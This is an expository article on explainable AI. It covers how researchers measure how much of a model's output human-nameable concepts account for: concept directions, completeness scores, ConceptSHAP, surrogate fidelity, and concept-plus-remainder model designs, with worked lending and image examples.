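# Measuring how much of a model's judgment human-nameable concepts account for

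## What does it mean for named concepts to account for a model's judgment?

Many AI models output a score for a photograph, a medical scan or a loan file, but no explanation. Researchers in explainable AI, who try to make such models understandable to people, measure how much of a model's output they can reproduce from properties that people have words for, such as a patient's bone spurs or a borrower's debts. Usually they cannot reproduce all of it. Measuring the remainder is easier than determining what it consists of and whether anyone could explain it in ordinary language.

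### Why a network's output comes without reasons

A deep neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations. A picture enters as a list of pixel brightnesses. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by stored weights, adds them up, applies a simple nonlinear function and passes the results on. The last layer produces the output, such as the probability that the picture shows a zebra. The numbers in between are the network's activations. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets the weights by adjusting them over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of networks, that "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

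MYCIN, a medical expert system of the 1970s, worked through explicit rules and could display the ones it had applied. The developers of a neural network can display every weight and activation, but none is labeled with a concept such as "high debt". A language model will give reasons if a user asks for them, but that text is another output of the same arithmetic and may not describe it. Jack Lindsey of the AI company Anthropic reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the company's model Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning.

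One way to explain an image model's output is to mark the pixels that mattered most to it. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, objected that people do not think in pixels. To test this, they trained models on captioned pictures, such as a photograph of a cab with the word "cab" under it, so that one model relied on the photograph and another on the caption. They then asked 50 people which model relied on which. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) reports that 52% of the people who used maps of important pixels answered correctly, about what guessing would give. People who used scores for how much each concept mattered were almost always right.

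### Named concepts as directions in a network

A named concept is a property that people have a word for and can recognise in a case, such as "striped", "well-groomed" or "high debt". We specify "named" because researchers often use "concept" more broadly. Barez and colleagues, for example, use it for any distinct, reusable unit of information, even one with no natural human description.

Sometimes the value of a named concept is already recorded, as a borrower's debts are, and sometimes people label the cases by hand. Researchers can also look for the concept inside the network, using a method that Kim and colleagues introduced. An analyst collects pictures of striped things (in some of their experiments, 30 from a search engine) and a batch of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at a chosen layer. If that layer has 500 activations, each picture is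 a point in a 500-dimensional space. A simple classifier then finds a flat boundary that separates the striped pictures from the random ones as well as it can. The direction perpendicular to that boundary represents "striped", and a new picture's score for stripes is how far its point lies along that direction.

The same direction can be used to test whether stripes matter to the output "zebra". For each zebra picture, the analyst computes whether a tiny step along the direction would raise the zebra output, then reports the share of pictures for which it would. Even random pictures yield a direction, so Kim and colleagues typically repeated the procedure 500 times with different random batches and kept only the concepts whose results stayed consistent.

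A labelled direction is not quite the same as the concept it is named after. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction they had built for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, presumably because CEOs wear pinstriped suits. According to *Explaining Explainability* (2024), such directions can be inconsistent across layers, entangled with the directions for other concepts, or dependent on where in the picture the property appears. A search for a direction can also fail. *FastCAV* (2025), following Kim and colleagues, takes poor separation between the two sets of pictures to mean that the network has not sufficiently learned the concept. That inference requires concepts to lie along straight lines, which Barez and colleagues, who review the evidence on both sides, call a useful approximation that holds in some settings. A failed search may therefore also mean that the network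 represents the concept in some other shape.

Researchers turned to directions partly because interpreting single neurons seemed hopeless. One famous neuron in an image model, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire disputes this view. He proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can understand most neurons in models of up to trillions of parameters. If he is right, models have many more nameable parts than the field had assumed, but researchers would still need to measure separately how much of the output those parts reproduce.

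### A lending model and its surrogate

Suppose a lender's model scores every applicant, and the scores have a variance of 100, so they typically lie about 10 points from the average. An analyst who cannot inspect the model wants to know how far ordinary properties account for its scores. She picks income, debt and payment history. These three properties are her vocabulary, the set of named concepts that the measurement uses. She then trains a surrogate, a simpler model that predicts the lender's scores from those properties alone. Training the surrogate on the lender's scores, instead of on who repaid, is called distillation. The surrogate's fidelity is how closely its outputs match the lender's scores, so it can be high even if the lender's model is wrong.

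She checks the surrogate on applicants it was not trained on. For each of them she takes the difference between the two scores, squares it, and averages the squares. The result, the mean squared error, is 30. With no properties at all, the best she could do is to guess the average score for everybody, and her mean squared error would then equal the variance, 100. R² is the share of the variation that the surrogate captures:

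R² = 1 − 30/100 = 0.70

The gap, which is the share of variance the surrogate does not reproduce, is 0.30. R² makes the surrogate look slightly better than it is because it uses squared errors. The typical error has fallen from 10 points to about 5.5 (the square root of 30), a reduction of about 45% rather than 70%. R² also depends on how much scores vary in the sample. With the same mean squared error of 30 but a score variance of only 40, R² would be 0.25.

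When the outcome to predict is a yes or a no, researchers often use the AUC instead. For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A related measure, the completeness score, is the share of a model's improvement over a baseline that a set of concepts can recover.

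In *Distill-and-Compare*, Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) did this exercise with real data from Lending Club, an online lender that published its loans together with its own risk ratings. They used loans from 2007 to 2011, rated on a scale from 2 to 36, and fitted three surrogates to the ratings using the same properties. A plain weighted sum of the properties had a root mean squared error of 3.27 points. A sum of flexible curves, one for each property, had an error of 2.60, and a random forest, which is more complex and harder to read, had an error of 2.48. A good part of what the weighted sum missed could therefore be explained by the same named properties with a more flexible surrogate.

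### What might be in the 0.30

The analyst's gap could contain several quite different things.

She may have left a concept off her list, such as how long the applicant has held the same job. Tan and colleagues probably ran into a missing concept when they studied COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. None of their surrogates, simple or complex, got the typical error below about 2 points on the 1-to-10 scale. Adding 3,000 people to the training data reduced it only from 2.0 to 1.98. They also trained a separate model on the real outcomes and found that the surrogate tended to err more where this model did, as one would expect if both lacked the same useful information. They concluded that the public data were likely missing one or more key properties that COMPAS uses.

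The gap may also come from an interaction, where the effect of one property depends on another. For example, debt might lower the lender's score only for applicants with a short payment history, while the surrogate treats the two separately. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) gives the extreme case. Each property is independently present or absent with equal probability, and the model answers "yes" exactly when an odd number of them are present. Someone who knows all the properties but one can do no better than guess, because the missing one flips the answer. The completeness score is zero without that last property and 1 with it, so a large gap can come from a single missing property.

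Some of what the named concepts leave unexplained may instead be noise. If the lender retrained its model from a different random starting point, individual scores would probably shift a little, and those shifts wouldn't correspond to any property of the applicant.

Part of a model's judgment may rest on a pattern that no one has a word for. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) give the example of move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised expert players, and they suggest that it came from a general pattern that people had not thought of and still do not understand. A lending model might likewise respond to a pattern in the timing of payments that no loan officer has noticed.

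The number 0.30 is the same in all these cases, and in any mixture of them.

### Predicting, reproducing and using

"These concepts account for the model's judgment" can mean that the concepts predict the real outcome, that they reproduce the model's output, or that the model uses them. In practice, one of these can be true when another is false, though people often conflate them.

Tan and colleagues describe a case in which some concepts helped predict the outcome but did not help reproduce the model's scores. The Chicago Police Department had released data behind a score for a person's risk of being involved in a shooting. The data included 16 properties, but the department said its model used only 8. The other 8, which included race and sex, were informative in a model trained on real outcomes but not in the surrogate trained on the police scores. An analyst who tested the concepts only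 against outcomes would have concluded that the police model used properties that had no visible effect on its scores.

Concepts can also reproduce an output that the model computes from something else. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar give the example of a model that responds only to whether an animal is black or white. Half the animals in the collection are cats and half are dogs, with 90% of the cats white and 90% of the dogs black. A surrogate that received only the concept "cat" would match the model on 90% of the pictures, but the two would disagree on a black cat. Even perfect fidelity would not show that the model uses the concepts, because two networks can compute the same outputs in different ways, as Barez and colleagues point out.

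A concept can be present inside a network without affecting its output. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example of a small network that takes three whole numbers, i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output copies the third unit and gives the other two a weight of zero. One can therefore read i + j off the first unit without error, even though altering that unit does not change the output. To find out whether a model uses a concept, one has to change the internal representation and see whether the output changes. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) did this with language models by removing a piece of information, such as a word's part of speech, and measuring whether the model's word predictions changed. How easily a property could be read off the representation was a poor guide to whether the model relied on it.

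The analyst's 0.70 measures only how well income, debt and payment history reproduce the judgments of the lender's model. She can't infer from it whether those concepts predict default, or whether the model uses anything resembling them.

### The claim about the gap

The leftover 0.30 could be read more strongly, as a measure of what no lay explanation could convey, meaning no explanation in ordinary language that a person without technical training could follow. Whether that reading is right depends on what makes up the gap in real models. Barez and colleagues write that translating a network into human terms inevitably loses something and that it remains unclear how much. On the stronger reading, the gap would measure that loss. Yeh, Kim and colleagues come close to this reading when they write that completeness can "shed light on how much" of what a network has learned may not be understandable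 to humans. But they have in mind concepts that an algorithm found inside the network, which might score very high and still make no sense to people, whereas the 0.30 is what somebody's list of words leaves out. A concept that has no word may also still have an explanation. Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for new words, accept that it may be possible to describe any concept in existing ones, though the description may be long and cumbersome.

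The claim that part of a model's judgment can't be put into named concepts matters a good deal to the people the model scores. Tan and colleagues note that risk scores have a long history in criminal justice, finance and hiring, and that the models behind them are typically proprietary or opaque. If the claim is true, lenders couldn't fully explain some loan decisions to applicants even if they wanted to, and lawmakers would have to decide whether to allow such decisions at all. If it is false, a lender could still use it to hide something, by listing three respectable properties, saying the remaining 0.30 can't be put into words, and leaving out that much of it was the applicant's postcode.

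## How is a completeness score calculated?

The analyst in the lending example could not look inside the lender's model, but researchers with access to a network can run a different test. At one layer, they pass on only the information that the concepts capture, then measure how much of the network's accuracy remains. Yeh, Kim and colleagues proposed this test and the resulting completeness score in a paper first posted in 2019 and revised for publication in 2020.

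### From a layer to a number

For a network that sorts photographs into 50 kinds of animal, the researchers pick a layer and treat everything up to it as the first half and everything after it as the second half. Each concept is a direction in that layer. Some directions come from labelled examples, as "striped" did in the work of Kim and colleagues, and others come from an algorithm that searches the activations for useful directions.

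For each patch of a photograph, the researchers measure how strongly the activations point along each concept direction. With 64 patches and 10 concepts, this gives 640 scores. Scores below a cut-off become zero, so a patch with only a faint trace of stripes counts as having none. Yeh and colleagues set the cut-off at 0.2 for artificial pictures, 0.3 for film reviews and zero for animal photographs.

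The second half of the network expects activations and cannot use concept scores directly. The researchers therefore train a mapping, g, from the concept scores back to the layer. Yeh and colleagues used a small two-layer network with 500 units for g. The second half keeps its original weights, takes the activations that g produces and names an animal. Training adjusts g until those names are correct as often as possible. The score is then

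completeness score = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the accuracy of the original network, and A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, here 1 in 50, or 2%. A_concepts is the best accuracy that any mapping g could achieve from the concept scores. In practice, researchers train a g and use its accuracy on held-out photographs, so they may underestimate A_concepts. If the network names 94% of the animals correctly and g names 80%, the score is (0.80 − 0.02) / (0.94 − 0.02) = 0.85, which means the concepts recover 85% of the network's advantage over guessing.

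### Shapes, animals and film reviews

Yeh and colleagues began with artificial pictures, for which they knew the right concepts. Each picture could contain any of 15 shapes, such as a star, in random colours and places. The network had to predict labels that depended on only five of the shapes, and it did so with 99.9% accuracy, so a good search should find those five.

The 2019 version of the paper measured completeness without g, by removing everything outside the concept directions from the activations and running the second half of the model on what was left. The directions found by the paper's algorithm scored 1.0. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, scored 0.5. Directions chosen with Kim and colleagues' test scored 0.20. That test picks concepts that matter to the output but doesn't check whether others are missing, and here it missed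 some of the five shapes.

For the final version, 20 graduate students looked at the ten picture fragments that best matched each direction and chose the shape the fragments shared. Their choices exposed problems with the rival methods. For example, some methods found the same shape twice, and principal component analysis produced a direction that mixed two shapes.

The authors then tested a network that recognised 50 kinds of animal with 94% accuracy. In the 2019 version, eight directions scored 0.99. The matching fragments mostly showed textures and colours, such as stripes, grass and sea ripples. Two of the eight directions seemed to stand for ripples, and the authors saw no significant difference between them. The final version used 53 directions, including some that the authors recognised as grass, a wolf-like face in two colours and a grey background that looked like asphalt.

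A language model that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative also had 94% accuracy. For this model, five directions scored 0.995 in the 2019 version and four scored 0.97 in the final one. Two of the final four matched broadly negative phrases, such as "wasting my time", and the other two matched broadly positive ones. Concepts this close to the answer will almost always score well, but saying that a review full of negative phrases gets a negative verdict doesn't explain much.

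These scores are also high because the algorithm searches for directions that maximise the score, while balancing this against two penalties that push each direction towards something a person could recognise. Yeh and colleagues advise making the penalties as strong as possible while the score stays high, usually above 0.95. A score of 0.97 is therefore partly a result of how they tuned the search, an advantage that a list of words written down beforehand would not have.

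### Dividing the score among the concepts

It is hard to determine how much each concept contributes to the score, as the exclusive-or example shows. In that example, a model answers "yes" exactly when an odd number of m properties are present. The score is 1 when the concept set includes all m properties, but if any one is left out, the best possible accuracy is 50%, the same as chance, and the score falls to (0.5 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.

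If we measured a concept's contribution by how far the score falls without it, each concept would contribute 1 and the total would be m. If we instead used the score with that concept alone, each would contribute 0 and the total would be 0. Neither total matches the actual score of 1.

Yeh and colleagues solve this with ConceptSHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payoff among players who cooperate. Imagine adding the concepts one at a time, in every possible order. A concept's share is the average amount by which the score rises when that concept joins. If η(S) is the completeness score of a set of concepts S, the share of concept i is

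share of i = Σ [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] × [ η(S with i) − η(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of concepts in S. In the exclusive-or example the score rises only when the last concept arrives. Each concept comes last in 1/m of the orders, so each gets a share of 1/m. With three concepts, each has a share of one third, although no concept could recover a third of the model's performance by itself.

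ConceptSHAP is the only rule for dividing a completeness score among concepts that meets four conditions. The shares add up to the total score, interchangeable concepts get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score gets nothing, and when two completeness measures are added together, each concept's share is the sum of its shares under the two measures. Under the second condition, if the two ripple directions in the animal network were interchangeable, each would get half the credit, and ripples would look less important than they are.

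The number of sets doubles with each extra concept, so 53 concepts give about nine quadrillion sets. Yeh and colleagues therefore estimated the shares by regression, which may be why their published shares don't add up to the total. For the film reviews, the five shares in the 2019 version add up to 1.21 instead of 0.995, and the four in the final version add up to about 0.90 instead of 0.97.

*LIBERTy* (2026), a benchmark for explanations of language models, still includes ConceptSHAP, but only to explain a model's behaviour across a whole dataset. If "high debt" had a share of 0.3 in the lending model, an applicant could not tell from that share whether debt had affected their own score.

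### Equal accuracy without agreement

The formula for the completeness score uses three accuracies, each measuring how often an answer matches the true label. The score does not measure fidelity, because the formula does not compare the answers from the concepts with the network's own answers.

Suppose a model and a surrogate that sees only the concepts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly in 90% of cases. The completeness score is (0.9 − 0.5) / (0.9 − 0.5) = 1, whether or not they make the same errors. They agree on every case if they are wrong on the same ones, but on only 80% if the model is wrong on one tenth of the cases and the surrogate on a different tenth.

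The completeness score can also be low when the surrogate closely matches the model. If a weak model is right 55% of the time and a surrogate copies it except in 5% of cases, all of which the model got right, the surrogate agrees with the model 95% of the time, but its accuracy is 50% and its completeness score is zero.

In the actual method, the concept route shares the second half of the network with the model, so their predictions probably agree more often than those of unrelated models would. But g is trained on the correct labels and can fix the network's mistakes or make new ones. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar compare the procedure to retraining part of the model.

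Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replaced the true labels with the model's own answers. They argue that whether an applicant later repaid is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession influences a lender's model. They also found that equally accurate models can weigh concepts differently. They trained a logistic regression and a random forest to classify images, and both were 87% accurate, but when predicting "cat", the forest put more weight on tails, torsos and legs, and the regression put more on eyes.

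Feng and colleagues start from three axioms for measuring a concept's influence on a model. The first is that one can assess each case separately and add up the results. The second is that splitting a case into two identical ones, which share its probability, changes nothing. The third is that the measure should be high when the concept and the model's answer go together. They then show that for a single yes-or-no concept and a model with two possible answers, the main term of the completeness score has a simple form. Write the model's answer h as +1 or −1. The best possible agreement with the model is

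½ + ½ × [ P(concept present) × |average h when present| + P(concept absent) × |average h when absent| ]

For example, suppose 40% of applicants have high debt, and the lender's model rejects 90% of them but only 20% of the others. If a rejection counts as +1 and an approval as −1, the average answer is 0.8 for applicants with high debt and −0.6 for the rest. The formula gives ½ + ½ × (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.6) = 0.84. This equals the accuracy of a surrogate that predicts rejection when debt is high and approval otherwise, which matches the model for 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Subtracting chance and dividing by the best possible improvement over chance gives a completeness score of (0.84 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.68.

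This version needs no trained g and no access to the model's internals, so an outsider could apply it to a proprietary model. But it needs enough cases for every combination of concepts, and 20 yes-or-no concepts have more than a million combinations. With that many concepts, a surrogate becomes necessary again.

Under this formula, completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient to predict the answer. Feng and colleagues contrast this with the test of Kim and colleagues, which they associate with necessity. "Persian cat" is sufficient for the answer "member of the cat family" but not necessary, since the animal could be a cheetah.

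Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, also compare the concepts with the model's outputs, but they use its numerical outputs rather than its final answers. Their score is the typical difference (root mean squared error) between those outputs and the best approximation that any mapping could compute from the concepts. Zero is perfect, and there is no fixed upper limit. They prove that the error must be small if the activations can be rebuilt closely from the concepts and the second half of the network does not amplify small differences much. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, the guarantee held in every test but was loose, with the actual error about a quarter of the guaranteed maximum at one layer and a tenth at another.

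Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, use agreement for a different purpose. They study models that decide partly from predicted concepts and partly from an extra channel of unlabelled numbers. One version of completeness for such models, based on information theory, divides the information that the concepts carry about the answer by the information that the concepts and the input carry about it together. Debot and Marra show that this score can equal 1 even when the model ignores the concepts and takes its answer entirely from the extra channel, provided that everything in the channel could be worked out from the concepts. They propose blocking the channel with a value that does not depend on the input and counting how often the model's answer stays the same.

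### Choices that change the score

The score depends on how flexible g is, even when the concepts stay the same. For example, if the model's judgment is the exclusive-or of two properties, a flexible surrogate computes it perfectly and scores 1. A surrogate that can only add up weighted properties and apply a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right, so its accuracy is 75% and it scores 0.5.

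Leaving out g can matter even more. The 2019 paper also defined completeness a second way, as how much less the network's outputs vary when the concepts are removed from the activations. When the algorithm started from labelled examples of the shapes and chose directions to maximise this second measure, the directions scored 1.0 on it and 0.0 on the first. They still matched the true shapes with an average accuracy of 94%, so a trained g could probably have recovered much of the network's performance from them. On ResNet-50, by contrast, Kůr and colleagues found that training a new mapping reduced the error by at most about 9%.

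The score also depends on which layer the activations come from. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) adapted the score to networks that process graphs, which are sets of points with links between them. One test used an artificial graph of 700 points, with 80 small "houses" of five points each attached to a larger structure. The network had to decide whether a point was at the top, middle or bottom of a house, or outside the houses. Magister and colleagues grouped the activations into clusters, treated each cluster as a concept, and measured how accurately a decision tree could predict the label from the cluster. The accuracy was 0.612 at the first layer and 0.964 two layers later. Late layers tend to score well because their activations are already close to the network's answer. The accuracy also rose from 0.810 with five clusters to 0.964 with ten.

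Magister and colleagues did not subtract a baseline. Two of their clustering methods each scored 0.431 at the first layer, but 300 of the 700 points lay outside the houses, so always answering "outside" would be right about 43% of the time.

Subtracting chance does not fully remove this problem. Suppose 90% of borrowers repay and a lender's model predicts correctly for 95% of them all. A surrogate that predicts repayment for everyone uses no concepts but is right 90% of the time. If chance means a coin toss, the surrogate's completeness score is (0.90 − 0.50) / (0.95 − 0.50) = 0.89. If the baseline is always giving the most common answer, its score is zero.

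A completeness score can also exceed 1. In a test on Reddit discussions, Magister and colleagues reported a completeness of 0.967 for a network with an accuracy of 0.899. If both figures were measured against the true labels, as their comparison suggests, Yeh and colleagues' formula with a baseline of 50% would give a score of about 1.17, because the concepts predicted the labels better than the network did.

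Finally, the score depends on the test cases, much as R² depends on how much the lender's scores vary in the sample. The concept "striped" might recover nearly all of a network's performance on photographs of zebras and horses, but almost none on photographs of zebras and tigers. A completeness score therefore describes a network, a set of concepts and a collection of cases together.

### Concepts without names

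The formula does not require the concepts to be ones that people can name or even recognise. Yeh and colleagues prove that, under very strict assumptions, principal component analysis finds the directions with the highest score, although it does not test whether those directions mean anything to people. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar point out that even a random direction carries some information about the answer. In a layer with 500 activations, 500 random directions would almost certainly be enough to rebuild the whole layer, if no cut-off removed the weak matches. The score would then be 1, even though nobody would have learned what the network responds to. Even a named direction may carry information beyond what its name means, a problem called leakage. Kůr and colleagues also state that their guarantees do not cover the meaning of the concepts, which has to be evaluated separately.

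Yeh and colleagues had such directions in mind when they suggested that completeness may show how much a network has learned that people cannot understand. A high score for these directions is a reason to suspect that the network has learned such things, but it does not measure how much of the network's performance is hard to explain. One could estimate that by showing the directions to people, removing those that nobody recognises and recalculating the score. The drop would still be difficult to interpret. In the exclusive-or example, removing one unrecognised direction out of twenty would lower the score from 1 to 0, even though people understood the other nineteen.

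## How is a complex model split into a nameable part and a remainder?

A completeness score measures how much of the model's judgment the named concepts miss, but it doesn't give researchers anything to examine. Other methods build a second model for this remainder, so that researchers can inspect it, switch it off, or find out which cases depend on it. The remainder's size and contents depend a good deal on how researchers fit the two parts.

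### Fitting the words first

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, approximate an image classifier with the sum of two linear models. The first sees only attributes that people have labelled in each picture, such as "bed" or "sky", recorded as present or absent. The second sees the activations in the classifier's next-to-last layer, which have no labels. For each possible answer, the surrogate computes

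score = weighted sum of labelled attributes + weighted sum of unlabelled features

and gives the answer with the highest score. The aim is fidelity to the classifier's answers.

Ramaswamy and colleagues first fit the attribute weights, with a penalty that pushes most of them to zero. They then freeze those weights and fit the second model to account for what the attributes miss. If they fitted both at once, the second model could copy the classifier's last layer, which computes the answer from the same activations. The combined model would then match the classifier very closely, but the attributes might get no weight.

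In the lending example, the split depends heavily on which part is fitted first. Income, debt and payment history capture 70% of the variance in the lender's scores, while the model's own activations would capture all of it. An analyst who fits the three properties first gets a split of 70 to 30, but if she fits the activations first, the split is 0 to 100 because nothing is left for the properties to explain. The 70% is a generous estimate of how much the model relies on these properties, because they are also credited with the effects of any other property correlated with them, as "cat" was with the effect of colour.

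An unrestricted second model would be as hard to understand as the classifier. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore allow it only a few new features, each a weighted sum of the activations. To choose how many, they find the fewest such features that could match the classifier on their own, then subtract the number of attributes already in use.

### Indoors, outdoors and sixteen kinds of scene

They tried this on a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene, and grouped its answers into broader categories. The attributes came from a different collection of pictures, in which people had marked objects and their parts. Of these attributes, 112 were common enough to use. They fitted the surrogate on about 11,800 pictures and tested it on about 3,900.

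A linear surrogate fitted on one set of pictures and tested on another will miss some of the network's answers, whatever information it receives. To see how many, Ramaswamy and colleagues gave a linear model all the activations and used the share of answers it matched as an upper limit. For indoor versus outdoor scenes, the limit was 97.7%, and six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of the network's answers.

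With 16 categories, 29 attributes reproduced only 46.2% of the network's answers, against a ceiling of 78.0% when the linear surrogate used all the activations. Adding four unlabelled features raised the match above 70%, and adding eight raised it above 75%. The 22 points between the ceiling and 100% come from the linear surrogate and the borrowed pictures, since the activations fully determine the network's answers. Attributing the whole 54-point shortfall to missing words would therefore overstate their effect.

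The 46.2% is also an average over categories with very different results. The attributes reproduced 99.0% of the network's "home or hotel" answers and 93.5% of those for commercial buildings and towns, but only 14.2% for workplaces. For seven of the 16 categories, including mountains and deserts, they reproduced none. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the picture collection contains more homes and hotels than other scenes. The same imbalance may make the 99.0% less impressive than it looks, since a surrogate that answered "home or hotel" for every indoor picture would reproduce every "home or hotel" answer and miss every other indoor category. The actual results were close to this, with 12.4% for shops and restaurants and zero for indoor transport, sports and culture.

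To interpret the unlabelled features, the researchers looked at the pictures that activated each one most and least. When they allowed only one or two features, the pictures had nothing obvious in common. With four, one feature picked out castle-like buildings, and pictures of people eating were among those that activated another least. People have words for castles and for eating, so at least part of this remainder could be named but wasn't on the list of attributes. Whether a remainder looks nameable can depend on how many features one divides it into. Ramaswamy and colleagues propose labelling such features and adding them to the attributes, which would shrink the remainder. They also warn against presenting a model as sufficiently interpretable just because its remainder has few dimensions.

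### A remainder that can be switched off

A concept bottleneck model predicts concepts first and then decides from those predictions alone. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) convert an existing network into one. They find a direction for each concept, as Kim and colleagues did, and train a sparse linear model to predict the correct label from the concept scores. Then they freeze this model and train a second linear model, which takes the network's activations as input and adds its output to the first model's. The structure resembles ELUDE, but they train on correct labels instead of the network's answers, so their results compare accuracy and do not measure fidelity.

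The original network classified small photographs into 100 categories with 70.1% accuracy. The concept part, which used 170 concepts, reached 52.0%, and the two parts together reached 68.0%. For telling malignant from benign skin lesions, the concept part used eight concepts that dermatologists use, such as a blue-whitish veil. Its AUC was 0.947, compared with 0.963 for the network. On a second collection of skin pictures, the concept part's AUC was 0.736, compared with 0.821 for the network. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also describe this result as matching the original, but the concept part lost about a quarter of the network's advantage over guessing. Adding the remainder raised the AUC to 0.801.

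They found that the remainder mostly changed predictions the concept part had got wrong and left its confident predictions alone. But they caution that the remainder may dominate when the concepts are insufficient.

Because the concept part is frozen before the remainder exists, anyone can drop the remainder later and recover exactly the model that concepts alone would have given. Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues (2026), in *The Standard Interpretable Model*, turn this property into a general condition, which they call isolation:

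train both parts, then switch off the remainder = switch off the remainder, then train

Their example is a model that recognises apples from the concepts "round" and "size" plus a remainder, an unlabelled feature for texture. If texture predicts apples more easily and both parts train together, the model soon relies on texture for its answers. Little error is left for the concept part to learn from, so it stops improving. An analyst who then switched off the texture feature would see the concept part perform poorly and might conclude that roundness and size are of little use, even if a model trained on them alone would have done well. To prevent this, the concept part can train on the errors in its own predictions. The remainder receives those predictions but trains without changing the concept part.

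Debot and Marra show how easily a remainder grows without such precautions. They trained models to add two handwritten digits, where the named concepts, the digits, fully determine the answer. Models trained only for accuracy still relied on their extra channel. In another test, a model judged whether a celebrity looked young. A penalty on using the channel shifted weight towards concepts such as grey hair and reduced accuracy by only about 0.2 percentage points.

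Even an isolated remainder may contain things that people can name. Debot and Marra use the example of the exclusive-or of two concepts, which a weighted sum of the two cannot compute. The extra channel can solve the problem by supplying two features, "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Both are easy to put into words, but they would count as part of the remainder.

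Isolating the remainder also doesn't make the nameable part any larger. Barbiero and colleagues trained small language models on simple stories, using 623 concepts, and measured their perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts the next word better. A model that predicted words from concepts alone had a perplexity more than ten times that of an ordinary model. Adding an isolated remainder closed most of the gap, but switching it off returned the perplexity to roughly the concepts-only level. Barbiero and colleagues conclude that the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability is an artefact of model design. Their design makes the concept part easy to extract, but most of the model's fluency in this experiment came from the remainder.

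*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports a similar dependence in a model whose internal state is the sum of known concepts, unlabelled concepts and a remainder. Without the remainder, concepts account for 100% of the state by construction, but the model's score on HellaSwag fell from about 0.36 to 0.31, and the developers kept the remainder. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the right continuation from four options, so guessing gives 0.25.

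Researchers also disagree about what should happen to the remainder when a person corrects a concept. Barbiero and colleagues want the correction to have the same effect whether or not the model includes a remainder. If setting "round" to zero lowers the concept part's score for "apple" by 0.5, the full model's score should also fall by 0.5. In their language models, adding an unconstrained remainder cut the effect of changing a concept to about a third of what it was with concepts alone, while their own design preserved about twice as much of the effect as the unconstrained remainder did. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and Laguna (2026) instead want the remainder to change too. In *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, they model its statistical links with the concepts, so that correcting one concept also updates the parts of the remainder that tend to vary with it. A correction could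 then move the output by more than the concept part alone would, which the first approach rules out.

### Sorting the cases

The methods so far add a remainder to every case. Ghosh, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Dividing and Conquering a BlackBox to a Mixture of Interpretable Models*, divide the cases instead, with a procedure they call "route, interpret, repeat":

1. A selector, which sees only the concepts, sends each case either to an expert or onwards. The expert is a simple model whose decisions people can write as logical rules. It learns mainly from the original network's outputs, with a small weight on the correct labels.
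2. A remainder network learns the difference between the original network's output and the expert's, concentrating on the cases that the expert did not take.
3. The remainder network takes the place of the original, and a new selector and expert divide up its cases in turn.

The process stops when the experts cover at least 90% of cases, or when the last remainder network's accuracy falls below 70%.

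Different experts can use different concepts to reach the same answer. For malignant skin lesions, one expert used a blue-whitish veil and regression structures (scar-like areas), and another also used irregular streaks, dots and globules. A single surrogate gave the same generic rule for all the lesions.

The results below are accuracies for the bird and animal tasks and AUCs for the medical tasks. Ghosh and colleagues tested both an older convolutional network and a transformer on the bird and animal tasks.

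| Task | Original network | Experts alone | Cases the experts cover | Experts plus remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, convolutional | 0.88 | 0.86 | 90% | 0.84 |
| Birds, transformer | 0.92 | 0.91 | 95% | 0.90 |
| Animals, convolutional | 0.89 | 0.87 | 91% | 0.86 |
| Animals, transformer | 0.99 | 0.97 | 94% | 0.94 |
| Skin lesions, first collection | 0.96 | 0.95 | 90% | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions, second collection | 0.85 | 0.84 | 94% | 0.82 |
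| Fluid around the lungs, chest X-rays | 0.91 | 0.87 | 98% | 0.86 |

The coverage of 90% to 98% partly reflects the researchers' settings, not just how much of each network people can put into rules. They had the procedure continue until coverage reached 90% and set a minimum share for each expert (60%, 20% and 15% for the X-rays).

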